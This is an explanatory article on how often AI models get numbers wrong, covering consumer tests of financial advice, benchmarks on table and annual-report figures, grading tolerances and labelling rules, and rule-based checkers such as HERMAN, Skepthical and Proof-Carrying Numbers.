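Rawte and colleagues class numeric nuisance as a mild type of hallucination. That is reasonable for an error in a browser's market share, but a wrong figure in financial advice can cost the reader money. Financial figures are also easy to get wrong because governments and banks change them, often on a fixed date, and older articles with the previous figures stay online.

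In September 2025, the British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions in four areas, including personal finance and consumer rights, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* One question, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?", contained a deliberate mistake. An ISA is a tax-free savings or investment account, and people could pay in at most £20,000 a year. Which? found that neither ChatGPT nor Copilot noticed the mistake. Laughlin points out in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT's advice could have led someone to break the tax authority's rules.

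The £25,000 figure came from the question, not from either assistant. The test resembles HILT's false headlines, except that the false claim was a number and came from someone who wanted advice. It also shows a limit of checking faithfulness, because a checker that treated the user's question as the source would accept the £25,000.

The tools also made errors in the test that did not depend on a planted figure. UKTN (2025) reports that they gave inaccurate figures on compensation for broadband customers, and TechRound reports that Meta AI gave wrong amounts for claims over delayed flights. TechRound lists overall scores, including 70% for Google's AI Overviews, 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI, which came last. The scores are for whole answers, so they do not show what share of the figures were wrong.

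In a separate article, Which? reports that ChatGPT recommended a savings account partly because a UK compensation scheme would cover deposits up to £85,000 if the bank failed. That figure had been correct until shortly before, but the limit rose to £120,000 on December 1, 2025. A saver with £100,000 in one bank might have believed that £15,000 was unprotected and moved it unnecessarily. This mistake is less harmful than exceeding the ISA allowance, because it makes the saver too cautious.

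In the same answer, ChatGPT did not mention that the interest rate on a Chase account would drop to 2.25% when a temporary bonus ended. An advertised rate can be correct on the day but still be a poor guide to what a saver will earn over a year.

A news article archived in the AI Incident Database quotes someone who found that ChatGPT had used the wrong tax credits and the wrong tax and insurance rates. The user knew enough to notice, but worried that other people asking the same question would have relied on the answer. One wrong rate makes the final amount wrong even if the arithmetic is correct, and the reader may see only that amount.

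A precise figure may look plausible but is still a guess if the question leaves out the information needed to calculate it. In another test, Which? asked five assistants how much the user could borrow for a mortgage, without giving an income or a deposit. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for more information before answering.

### The Gouda advertisement

A number can also be false without the model having made it up. In a Google advertisement for the 2025 Super Bowl, Gemini wrote a product description for a Wisconsin cheese shop that put Gouda at 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption. No reliable statistics support this figure, and it is almost certainly far too high, given how much cheddar, mozzarella and fresh cheese people eat.

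When a blogger pointed out the error, a Google executive replied that it was not a hallucination, because several websites gave the same figure. Google still removed the figure from the advertisement. The Verge then reported that the description had been on the shop's own website since 2020, before Gemini existed. The advertisement is therefore poor evidence of what Gemini would write unaided, but the executive's reply raises the question of whether repeating an error from a website counts as a hallucination.

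He had a point under Bang and colleagues' definition, which does not count false figures as hallucinations if they appear in the model's training data or input. The Gouda claim is a numerical hallucination if the test is factual accuracy. Either way, the model did not fabricate the number, because people had already published it.

The distinction affects how to prevent the error. A model that invents a figure may do better if a developer gives it documents to work from. If the documents are wrong, this can make matters worse, because the model can then cite a source for the false figure. Counting the websites that agree doesn't help much, since they may have copied the number from one another. To check the figure, someone would have to trace it back to the original measurement, if there was one.

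Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the model had access to. Copilot's claim that NATO has 30 members is easy to explain because Copilot cited an outdated article. Without that citation, the claim could have come from old training data or a guess.

### Why examples cannot give an error rate

Most of the assistants' errors started from a real number that was out of date or belonged to something else, but HILT's wedding with 50 guests did not. Web search may explain some of this difference, because an assistant that has just retrieved an article has real figures to misuse. Journalists' choice of examples could also contribute. An old membership figure from a 2023 article is easy to explain in a sentence, whereas a wrong number of unknown origin is less instructive and may never appear in a report.

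Errors get more attention than correct answers. In the test with the mortgage question, all five assistants correctly identified the two main types of equity release, a way for homeowners to borrow against their property. The press is much less likely to repeat that result than the error about the £25,000 allowance.

The EBU study avoids this problem by rating every answer, but its 20% covers inaccuracies of any kind, not just wrong numbers. These include altered quotations and answers that named Francis as the current pope after his death. The 20% is also a share of answers, not of figures. If 100 answers contained ten figures each, and 20 of the answers had one wrong figure, 20% of the answers would contain a number error but only 2% of the figures would be wrong.

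## How often do current models get numbers wrong?

No published test gives a single reliable rate. Studies that examine numerical errors closely mostly used models at least a year old, while tests of the newest models group numerical errors with other factual errors. Error rates also depend heavily on whether the model is given the source or answers from memory.

### Reading values from a table

The most detailed study of copying from tables is *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (June 2026). It measures "data referencing errors", which are failures to find and cite information in the input correctly. These include incorrect citations, such as an invented value or one from the wrong row or column, and omissions, where a model leaves out part of a set it needs, such as one row of a list.

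In one example, a model was asked which country won the most silver medals. It listed seven silvers for the Soviet Union, which had won seven golds but only three silvers. It therefore missed the correct answer, Sweden, which had won four. In another example, Qwen3-8B was asked to count the first places in a table of 20 cycling results. It listed only 19 rows and answered 16 instead of 17. It rechecked its list several times and left out the same row each time.

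The researchers used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a judge to find these errors in the models' responses, including their written reasoning. They gave it the correct answer to each question because it sometimes missed errors without one. In the medal example, it detected the mix-up over the seven silvers only when it had the answer. Three annotators with PhD-level training checked 100 of the judgments made with the answer and considered 92.67% of them correct on average.

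The table gives the results on WikiTableQuestions (WTQ), a set of questions about Wikipedia tables.

| Model | Responses with a referencing error | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.71% | 78.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.04% | 77.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.18% | 75.69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.56% | 43.32% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 19.29% | 76.10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.52% | 57.76% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 37.96% | 59.78% |
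| Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.04% | 49.47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.48% | 55.71% |

Table-R1-Zero-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra training on table tasks. The training raised its share of correct answers from 43% to 76% but did not reduce its referencing errors, so answering correctly and referencing accurately seem to be partly separate skills.

Qwen3-8B's error rate also varied with the type of table. It was 33.57% on FinQA, a set of questions about companies' earnings reports, and 14.04% on WTQ. Telling the model to use only the table and make every cited value match it exactly lowered the WTQ rate only slightly, to 12.50%.

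Qwen3-8B still reached the right answer in 46.89% of its WTQ responses that contained a referencing error. On another test, it misquoted a score of 0.714 as 0.704 while checking whether 0.763 was higher, but the error didn't change the result of the comparison. A test that marks only final answers would miss such errors, but they could still mislead a reader who reuses figures from the reasoning.

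These rates include omissions and errors in cells that contain names or other words, as well as wrong numbers. The researchers describe their models as having 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, but for Llama 4 Scout this counts only the 17 billion it uses at a time. They did not test the larger commercial models that most people use, which may well make fewer errors.

The researchers also trained a "critic", a model with 4 billion parameters, to detect referencing errors without being given the right answer. Training raised its average F1 from 69.5% to 78.2%. Half of the 3,600 test passages contained an error, so flagging every passage would have scored 66.7%, only 2.8 points below the untrained model. The labels came from Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the score measures agreement with another model, not with people.

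Even so, the critic helped reduce errors when the model retried flagged passages, up to eight times. Qwen3-8B's error rate on WTQ fell from 14.04% to 10.08%, and Distill-Qwen-7B's fell from 46.04% to 30.59%. Their shares of correct answers rose by 1.1 and 4.5 percentage points, respectively. The same model could therefore avoid many of its errors on another attempt.

### Finding and calculating figures in annual reports

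A second test comes closer to measuring how often models get numbers wrong, because every answer is a figure. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid figures in sentences from large American companies' annual reports and had models restore each one from the report's tables and the neighboring sentences. Some figures were in a single table cell, while others required a calculation.

Financial experts sorted a first set of 300 figures by how much work it took to find them. The table shows the share of these figures that four of the 16 models restored correctly.

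| Model | One cell (212 figures) | One item, different periods or categories (58) | Two items (22) | Three or more items or several steps (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0% | 36.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |

Accuracy generally falls as the calculation gets harder, but the last column is based on only eight figures, so 37.5% means three correct answers.

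The pattern is less regular in a larger set of 2,406 figures from 453 companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on calculations with two items (96.3%) than on simple lookups (91.8%). Gemini restored nine of the ten most complex figures, Claude Sonnet 4 restored eight and GPT-4.1 restored three. Over the whole set, Claude Sonnet 4 got 4.4% of the figures wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.1%, GPT-4.1 10.8% and Llama 3.3 70B 63%.

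The larger set is probably easier than real reports, because the researchers kept a figure only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that the context was enough to work it out. This would exclude many ambiguous cases. They then took each figure's type from the models that had restored it correctly. Only 2,386 of the 2,406 figures have a type, presumably because no model restored the other 20 correctly, so the breakdown by type leaves out some of the hardest cases.

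One number in the breakdown also looks like a misprint. The paper gives Claude Sonnet 4 an accuracy of 82.6% on figures that compare periods or categories, but the model's overall score of 95.6% is possible only if its accuracy on these figures is about 96%.

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026), a benchmark on checking financial statements, misquotes the study's results. It states that top models in FAITH fell from 95.6% on simple lookups to near 0% on the most complex calculations. The 95.6% is Claude Sonnet 4's score on all types together, and that model restored eight of the ten most complex figures in the same set.

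Many of the wrong answers had the right digits but the wrong scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Financial tables often state the unit once, in a heading, so a model can copy a cell correctly and still omit "million". Correcting these errors alone would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. This is evidence against the Nikkei researchers' view that errors of scale are characteristic of human writing.

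Other errors came from choosing the wrong calculation. One report described a fund that bought a 90% interest in a venture, which then bought a shopping center for $62.1 million. The hidden figure was the price of the interest, $20.2 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. They left out a mortgage of nearly $40 million, which a model could work out from a table elsewhere in the report. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro subtracted the mortgage before taking 90%. The other two models multiplied correctly, so checking their multiplication would not reveal the error.

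### Answering from memory

Models make far more errors on obscure facts when they have no source. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) selected and corrected 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which OpenAI compared o4-mini with GPT-5-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score. It answered 98.9% of the questions, 55.3% correctly and 43.6% incorrectly. GPT-5 also got about 44% wrong. Claude Opus 4 answered only 35.5% of the questions, 19.2% correctly and about 16% incorrectly.

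These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers deliberately kept difficult questions, such as how many games a college basketball player played in one season. They also report that models with access to search and other tools score almost perfectly.

Haas and colleagues don't report whether models get dates and numbers wrong more often than names. They label each question by type of answer, and dates alone make up 32.8% of the original SimpleQA, but they give each model one score for all types combined. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, leaves open whether a model that is accurate in short answers is also accurate in long ones.

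The best available figures for the newest models come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which covers facts of every kind, not only numbers. The company reports accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and a "hallucination rate", the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer.

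In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model, but at its maximum effort setting it guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In late October, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Developers can influence how readily a model guesses by rewarding or penalizing guesses in training.

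The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't answer correctly, but it is easily misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest is wrong on about 24% of all questions, while one that answers 20% correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest is wrong on about 9%. A model that never answered would have a perfect rate. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, while the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly.

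Scores from different months may not be comparable. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models' net scores, which combine correct and wrong answers, fell as a result, although the models had not become worse.

### One man's biography

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) gave 33 models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in each response. Monperrus, a software researcher, could check these statements about himself without looking anything up. Thirteen models made no errors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two errors, Gemini 3 Pro four, Grok 4 nine and gpt-oss-20b at least ten.

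Several of the errors were wrong years. GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b gave his year of birth as 1978 instead of 1981. He finished his PhD in 2008, but three models wrote 2007 and two wrote 2009.

A single biography cannot rank models reliably. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, made two errors, while Gemini 3 Pro made four. Length also matters, because Monperrus counted errors per biography rather than per statement. The longest response, from gpt-oss-20b, had the most errors and was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, which had none.

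### Tolerance changes the rate

Studies disagree partly because they differ in how close a figure must be to count as correct. The original SimpleQA grader required a number to match to the last significant figure. When asked exactly how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, one model answered 2,111,532. The reference figure is 2,111,578, so the grader marked the answer wrong.

Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with a range of accepted answers for each number. Counts up to 50 must still be exact. Most figures from 51 to 10,000 can be off by about 1%, and larger ones by about 5%. The castle answer now passes, as would any figure from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

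This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the 1,073 questions then in the set. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracy rates, one over all questions and one over those the model attempted. Gemini attempts nearly every question, so about 20 answers went from wrong to right. The ranges are reasonable for testing what a model knows, but a grader using them would miss a miscopied digit in an annual report.

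Other benchmarks define errors differently. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, instructs its AI judge to mark 0.12 wrong if the correct value is 0.125, unless the question specifies a tolerance. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), a test of facts about Nigeria, the judge accepts numbers that are "very close" and numbers without their units. *MMhops-R1* (2025) accepts both 1980 and 1982 for the date when Greece joined the European Communities, which was January 1, 1981. By that standard, none of the wrong PhD years in Monperrus's biographies would count as errors.

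A tolerance can also allow vague answers to count as correct. Zhang and colleagues round the model's figure and the true figure to the precision of the less precise one before comparing them. This sensibly treats $1,230 million and $1.23 billion as equal, but "$1 billion" would also match $1.23 billion.

### Errors per response, per fact and per figure

Rates also depend on what researchers count. The EBU's 20% and the rates in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* are shares of responses, not of cited values. If each of Qwen3-8B's responses cited 20 cells and every citation was equally likely to be wrong, an error rate of only 0.75% per citation would lead to errors in 14% of responses, the rate reported for the model. FAITH's error rates are shares of individual figures, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table study.

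In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) split each response into separate facts and calculated the share that was unsupported. For GPT-4, by then an old model, this share ranged from 4% to 86% depending on the task. The tasks included writing biographies, summarizing news and finding references for false claims. An average over such different tasks would depend mostly on which ones the researchers chose.

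### Labelling rules

The same answers can also get very different error rates under different definitions of an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, October 2026) compared labelling methods on 900 answers from three small open models. Each question came with a short reference answer. A person labelled an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false claim. Under a stricter faithfulness rule, an answer also counted as hallucinated if it contained anything the reference did not support.

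The rules give different results when a model adds something true. Suppose the question is when the Brooklyn Museum opened and the reference is "1897". A model answers that the museum opened in 1897 and is New York City's second-largest public art museum. The answer is correct, but the strict rule counts it as a hallucination because the reference doesn't mention the museum's size.

The error counts in the paper imply the following overall rates for the 900 answers:

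| Labelling method | Answers labelled as hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Human annotator, factual correctness | 45% |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 48% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness to the reference | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness to the reference | 49% |
| Entailment model, faithfulness to the reference | 96% |
| Word overlap with the reference | 30% |

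The entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text supports another, flagged nearly everything because a reference of a few words rarely supports a whole sentence. GPT-5.4 came close to the human rate once it was told that missing information was not an error in itself. Claude Opus 4.7 was already close under the stricter wording, so two leading judges can produce very different rates from the same instructions.

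The paper does not separate numbers from other claims, but the problem clearly applies to them. If a model adds a correct population or date to its answer, a strict judge can flag it. That strictness may be right when the task is to summarize a given document.

### Mistakes by the judge

A judge with the right rule still makes mistakes, and these distort low error rates most. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of clean responses and misses no errors, a true error rate of 40% is measured as 43%, but a true rate of 1% is measured as about 6%. The 5.71% error rate for gpt-oss-20b in the table study is low enough for such false alarms to matter.

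Some judges are much worse than that. Panda asked models whether sets of financial statements contained a numerical inconsistency. In nine of 14 complete runs, the model reported an inconsistency in 95% to 100% of the statements that had none. The best-calibrated model raised no false alarms and found all 62 planted errors when the statements gave unrounded figures, but it found only 79% of them when Panda rounded the figures, as companies do in published accounts.

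Monperrus tested five models as judges on an easier task. He gave them a list of false statements he had already found, and they had to identify which ones appeared in each biography. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro, which had made four errors in its own biography of him. A judge working from such a list cannot find an error that is not on it, such as a wrong year that no earlier model had written.

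## How can a number be checked against its source by rule?

A program can check a figure by finding the matching entry in the source and comparing the two values. The comparison is simple arithmetic and gives the same result every time, whereas an AI judge may not. Finding the right entry is harder, because the same number can appear several times in a source with different meanings.

A basic checker works in six steps:

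1. Find the figures in the text.
2. Convert the figures and the source values to the same units and scale.
3. Identify each figure's referent.
4. Find the source entry with that referent.
5. Compare the two values, allowing for a tolerance.
6. Report whether the figure matches, differs or has no entry to compare it with.

### A worked example

Suppose Harlow Foods publishes these results, in millions of dollars:

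| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,260 | 1,310 |
| Operating profit | 96 | 118 |
| Capital spending | 74 | 96 |

A model then writes this summary:

> Harlow's revenue rose 4% to $1.31 billion in 2025, and its operating profit was $96 million.

The first two figures are correct, but the operating profit should be $118 million. Each step of the check can go wrong.

To find the figures, the program searches for digits, which returns 4, 1.31, 2025 and 96. It has to treat 2025 as a period, not a value to look up. If the model had written that profit "rose by almost a quarter", the search would have found nothing to check.

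A checking program should convert both numbers to the same unit and scale before comparing them. "$1.31 billion" and 1,310 in a table labeled "in millions of dollars" should both become 1,310,000,000 dollars. If the program ignores the label, it will compare 1.31 billion with 1,310 and flag a correct figure as an error.

The words around "$96 million" don't name a company or a year, so the program has to carry over "Harlow" and "2025" from earlier in the sentence to identify what the figure refers to. Without the year, it has two entries for operating profit to choose from, one of which is 96.

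**Finding the source entry.** Using the full referent, the program looks up Harlow's operating profit for 2025 and gets 118. A cruder program that only searches the table for 96 would find it twice, as the operating profit for 2024 and the capital spending for 2025, and so accept the only false figure in the sentence. It would also reject the 4%, which is correct but not in the table.

**Comparing the values.** The difference between 96 and 118 is too large for any sensible tolerance. But a tolerance of 5% would accept a model's answer that gave the 2024 revenue, $1.26 billion, as the revenue for 2025, because it is only 3.8% too low. A better rule bases the tolerance on how precisely the figure is written. "$1.26 billion" is written to the nearest $10 million, so the tolerance would be $5 million.

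The program should report the 4% as having no entry, not as wrong, unless it can calculate the growth itself. For the operating profit, a useful report would include the correct value and a note that 96 is the value for 2024, so that an editor could see that the model had probably used the wrong column.

### Why a search for the value is not enough

A short wrong number can easily match a number in the source by chance. If a source contains 100 random two-digit numbers, a random wrong two-digit figure has a 67% chance of matching at least one of them. For four-digit numbers, the chance is about 1%. But a value that a model takes from the wrong row or year always matches, however long it is.

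*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) measured how often matching by value links a value in a report to the right entry in the source data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote reports on 20 basketball games from the RotoWire dataset, and a simple program linked each entry in a game's data to every place in the report where its value occurred. Only 35% of the links were correct in the GPT-3.5 reports and 46% in the GPT-4 reports.

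False matches are especially likely in a box score because it has many small numbers. RotoWire's own extraction metric avoids some of them by looking up the player and the statistic along with the number.

### HERMAN, an early checker for news summaries

In a news article, the program has to work out from the wording what each number refers to, because there is no row and column to look up. Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020) built HERMAN to do this in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. It checks dates, times, percentages, sums of money, measurements, ordinals such as "third" and other numbers in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.

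In one example, an article about a new volcanic eruption mentioned that the same volcano had killed more than a dozen people when it erupted in 2014. A model's summary said the new eruption had killed at least 11.

HERMAN is a small neural network that learned from examples, not a set of hand-written rules. The researchers labelled each article's original summary as verified. They then made an unverified copy by replacing its quantities with others of the same type from the article, such as one date with another, so searching the article for the new values would not have revealed the errors. On a test set with equal numbers of verified and unverified summaries, HERMAN classified about 80% correctly.

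Some of the labels were probably wrong. The original summaries were the opening sentences of the articles, and HERMAN could check them only against the rest of the text. About 55% of the summaries contain a quantity, but fewer than 16% of those in the test set contain one that also appears in the rest of the article. In some cases the article supports the quantity in other words, such as "all three vehicles" for a "three-car" crash. In others, the researchers may have labelled as verified a figure that the rest of the text did not support.

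Zhao and colleagues used HERMAN to pick the highest-scoring of several summaries a model had produced for each article, not to correct them. Three volunteers then compared 37 of HERMAN's choices with the model's original first choices. All three agreed on which summary was more faithful in 19 cases, and they preferred HERMAN's choice in 12 of these. A result at least that favorable would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence that HERMAN helped.

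HERMAN's results in individual cases were mixed. For an article about the death of a three-year-old girl, it replaced a summary that gave her correct age with one that gave her age as six. Another article reported that a tax on insurance would increase "from 6% to 9.5%". HERMAN chose a summary with an increase "by 9.5%" over one with an increase "by 9%", and all three volunteers preferred HERMAN's choice. The number 9.5 appears in the article, but as the new tax rate; the increase was 3.5 percentage points.

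### Three levels of difficulty in financial summaries

Some checkers start with figures in a recognizable format, such as amounts of money. Li and Liu wrote rules for each of their three levels of financial hallucination and tested how much the rules catch in summaries:

- Level 1 looks for numbers with a currency symbol or code.
- Level 2 looks for large amounts without a currency marker, such as "3.3 billion", and searches the source for them.
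- Level 3 looks for claims that imply a quantity, such as "remained stable", and checks whether the key word appears in the source.

They compared Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with two versions they had trained further. One was trained on 1,000 examples of financial writing tasks, and the other on about 3,500 examples that also covered financial knowledge and calculations. Each model summarized 240 passages, 80 from real annual reports and the rest synthetic. Half of the passages contained no absolute amounts, though some of those had percentages.

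The table gives the share of summaries that the rules flagged at each level.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Also trained on knowledge and calculation | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract gives the last model's level 1 rate as 98%, but its detailed count of 218 of 240 summaries matches the 90.8%. The original model's count, 15 of 240, works out to 6.3%, not 5.4%. Neither discrepancy changes the main result that both kinds of financial training made the model invent far more amounts.

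A rule that checks only currency amounts misses wrong percentages. One source passage reported that a company's data center revenue had grown by 142% and gave no amounts of money. The original model kept the 142%, but the model trained on financial writing reported revenue of "USD 1.3 billion" and growth of 13%. The currency rule would catch the invented revenue but not the wrong growth rate.

Li and Liu assign unsupported percentages to level 3, but their rules probably missed many. The phrase "growth of 11%" appeared in 20% of the last model's summaries, while the rules flagged only 13.3% of its summaries at level 3 for any reason. If all of those growth rates were wrong, the rules missed at least a third of them.

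Two people also checked 200 summaries by hand. The next table covers the cases on which they agreed.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations the rules missed | 1 of 88 | 34 of 73 | 16 of 35 |
| Clean summaries the rules flagged | 7 of 54 | 2 of 53 | 9 of 75 |

Level 2 missed 34 of the hallucinations, almost half. In 32 of those cases, the source had no absolute amounts, so the hallucinations should have been easy to catch. The misses may matter less than they seem, because the annotators sometimes counted the "3.3 billion" in "USD 3.3 billion" as a separate level 2 error, even though the currency rule would already have caught it. Li and Liu also warn that level 2 can miss an invented value that happens to match an unrelated number in the source.

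Most of the false alarms at levels 1 and 3 involved the original model. On real passages with amounts, the currency rule flagged 14 of that model's 40 summaries, but Li and Liu attribute these flags to amounts the model had copied faithfully. The conversion step is a likely cause, since a checker can fail to recognize "$5 million" if the source writes it differently.

At level 3, the rules flagged 33 of the original model's summaries of the 80 synthetic passages without amounts. Li and Liu say most of these were faithful paraphrases, with phrases such as "remained stable" that were also in the source. The rules were supposed to ignore a phrase if its key word appeared in the source, so this safeguard does not seem to have worked as described. The level 3 rates alone would make the original model look like the worst of the three, although Li and Liu put its true rate near zero.

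### Recomputing derived figures

A checker has to calculate Harlow's 4% growth from other entries, and it can choose the wrong calculation. The correct calculation is 50/1,260, or 4.0%. Dividing 50 by the 2025 revenue instead gives 3.8%.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, describe a system that leaves such arithmetic to ordinary code. Their AI reviewer of scientific papers, Skepthical, has a module for numbers that works as follows:

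1. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 read the paper separately and list numerical statements to check. For each one, they quote at least eight consecutive words, copy the number exactly as printed and choose one of eleven kinds of check.
2. Code keeps a statement only if the two models agree on the quotation, the number and the kind of check.
3. GPT-4.1 receives the quotation without the number that the other models reported, and states which number is printed there. If its answer differs, the system drops the statement.
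4. A fixed Python function for each kind of check does the arithmetic.
5. GPT-5.5 reads the whole paper again for errors that the code missed. The system marks these findings as not mechanically verified and discards any whose supporting quotation is not in the paper.

Four of the eleven checks test sums: row totals, column totals, percentages that should add up to 100, and other parts that should add up to a stated total. Three recalculate a ratio, a difference or a percentage of a stated quantity. The other four compare values that should agree, such as a result in the abstract and in the body, repeated mentions of a constant, a rounded number and its original, or two whole numbers.

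To test Skepthical and other AI reviewers, the researchers planted errors in recent papers. One paper reported a speedup of about 200 times, from about 13 hours to 4 minutes, and the researchers changed the 4 minutes to 6. A ratio check can detect this error because 13 hours is 780 minutes, and dividing that by 6 minutes gives a speedup of only 130 times.

Skepthical found 36 of 45 planted number errors (80%) in 15 astrophysics papers. Its numerics module found 27, and other parts of the review found the rest. Some of the 27 may have come from the final reading by GPT-5.5, so the fixed functions found at most 60% of the planted errors. Every error the module missed was in a statement it had not selected for checking.

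Requiring two models to agree probably contributes to such misses. If each model independently listed 80% of the statements worth checking, only 64% would appear on both lists. But the agreement rule and the blind rereading also make the system less likely to check a number that a model has misread or invented.

The detection rate was no better than that of a good model working alone. GPT-5.5 also found 80% of the number errors in the astrophysics papers when the researchers simply asked it for a referee report. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run its own programs, found 91% with Skepthical's detailed instructions. On 15 machine-learning papers, Skepthical found 91%, as did GPT-5.5 with those instructions. The advantage of fixed code is that somebody can inspect and repeat each calculation.

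Like the GRIM test, Skepthical's number checks can find only figures that conflict with something else in the same paper.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A chatbot can also check figures before it displays them. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) presents a method developed at the World Bank. The model tags each figure with its source entry, and the program that displays the answer compares the two values, so the model cannot mark its own figures as correct.

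Each source entry is a record called a claim, which contains:

- an identifier, such as "clm_7ef6"
- an indicator, such as GDP growth
- an entity, such as the Philippines
- a time, such as 2024
- a reference value, such as 5.7
- a unit, such as percent
- other information, such as the version of the dataset.

When a user asks a question, the application retrieves the relevant claims from a database. The model is instructed to put every figure from the data inside a tag with the claim's identifier. The display program then uses the identifier to find the claim and compares its value with the model's figure.

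Let v be the figure in the answer, converted to the claim's unit, and v* the reference value. There are four matching rules:

- **Exact:** v = v*.
- **Rounded:** round(v, d) = round(v*, d), where d is the number of decimal places. With d = 0, "6%" matches 5.7%.
- **Alias:** v × s = v*, where s is an approved scale. With s = 1,000, "5.7 thousand" matches 5,700.
- **Tolerance:** |v − v*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v*|), and the text includes a word such as "about". Here δ is a fixed margin and ρ a relative one. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the margin around 5.7% is 0.285 points, so "about 5.9%" matches and "about 6%" does not.

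A developer or data provider decides which rules to allow. A drug dose might have to match exactly, for example, while a growth rate could be rounded to one decimal place. A figure passes if it satisfies any of the allowed rules, and the program then gives it one of three labels:

- **Verified:** the figure has a tag and matches the claim. The program displays a mark, and the user can see where the value came from.
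- **Bare:** the figure has no tag, so it appears without a mark.
- **Flagged:** the figure has a tag but fails the check, so it appears with a warning.

Solatorio proves several guarantees about this procedure. A figure gets the verified mark if and only if it has a tag and matches the claim in it under an allowed rule, so a missing tag, an unknown identifier or a failed comparison leaves the figure unverified. A model can't fake the mark by writing a tick or the word "verified", because the display program ignores such text. Allowing more rules never removes an existing mark.

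These guarantees follow almost directly from how the program works. They are still useful, because an ordinary chatbot displays copied and invented figures in the same way. An optional extension adds digital signatures to the claims, so the program can detect whether somebody has altered the data.

### Testing the rules of Proof-Carrying Numbers

The rounding rule is flawed as written because it rounds both the figure in the answer and the reference value. Suppose the reference value is 5.7% and the rule allows rounding to whole numbers. If the model writes "6.4%", both values round to 6, so the program marks 6.4% as verified. It would accept anything from 5.5% up to, but not including, 6.5%. A better rule would round only the reference value and check that the answer's figure equals the result, v = round(v*, d). This accepts "6%" but rejects "6.4%".

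Rounding to fewer decimal places can also make a check stricter. The values 5.46 and 5.54 match at one decimal place, because both round to 5.5, but not at whole numbers, where they round to 5 and 6. A developer who wants a more lenient check should therefore keep one-decimal rounding and add whole-number rounding to the allowed rules, since dropping the one-decimal rule could make some figures lose their marks.

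The exact rule has the opposite problem, since it flags acceptable rounding. In Solatorio's demonstration, the database gives Philippine growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model answers "5.69%", and the program displays a warning, even though the answer is accurate enough for almost any reader.

A more serious weakness is that the rules check whether a number matches the tagged claim, but not whether the sentence is about the same thing as that claim. If a model writes "Inflation in the Philippines was 5.7% in 2024" and tags the figure with the claim for GDP growth, the program marks it as verified. The same would happen if the model gave Harlow's operating profit for 2025 as "$96 million" and tagged the figure with the claim for 2024.

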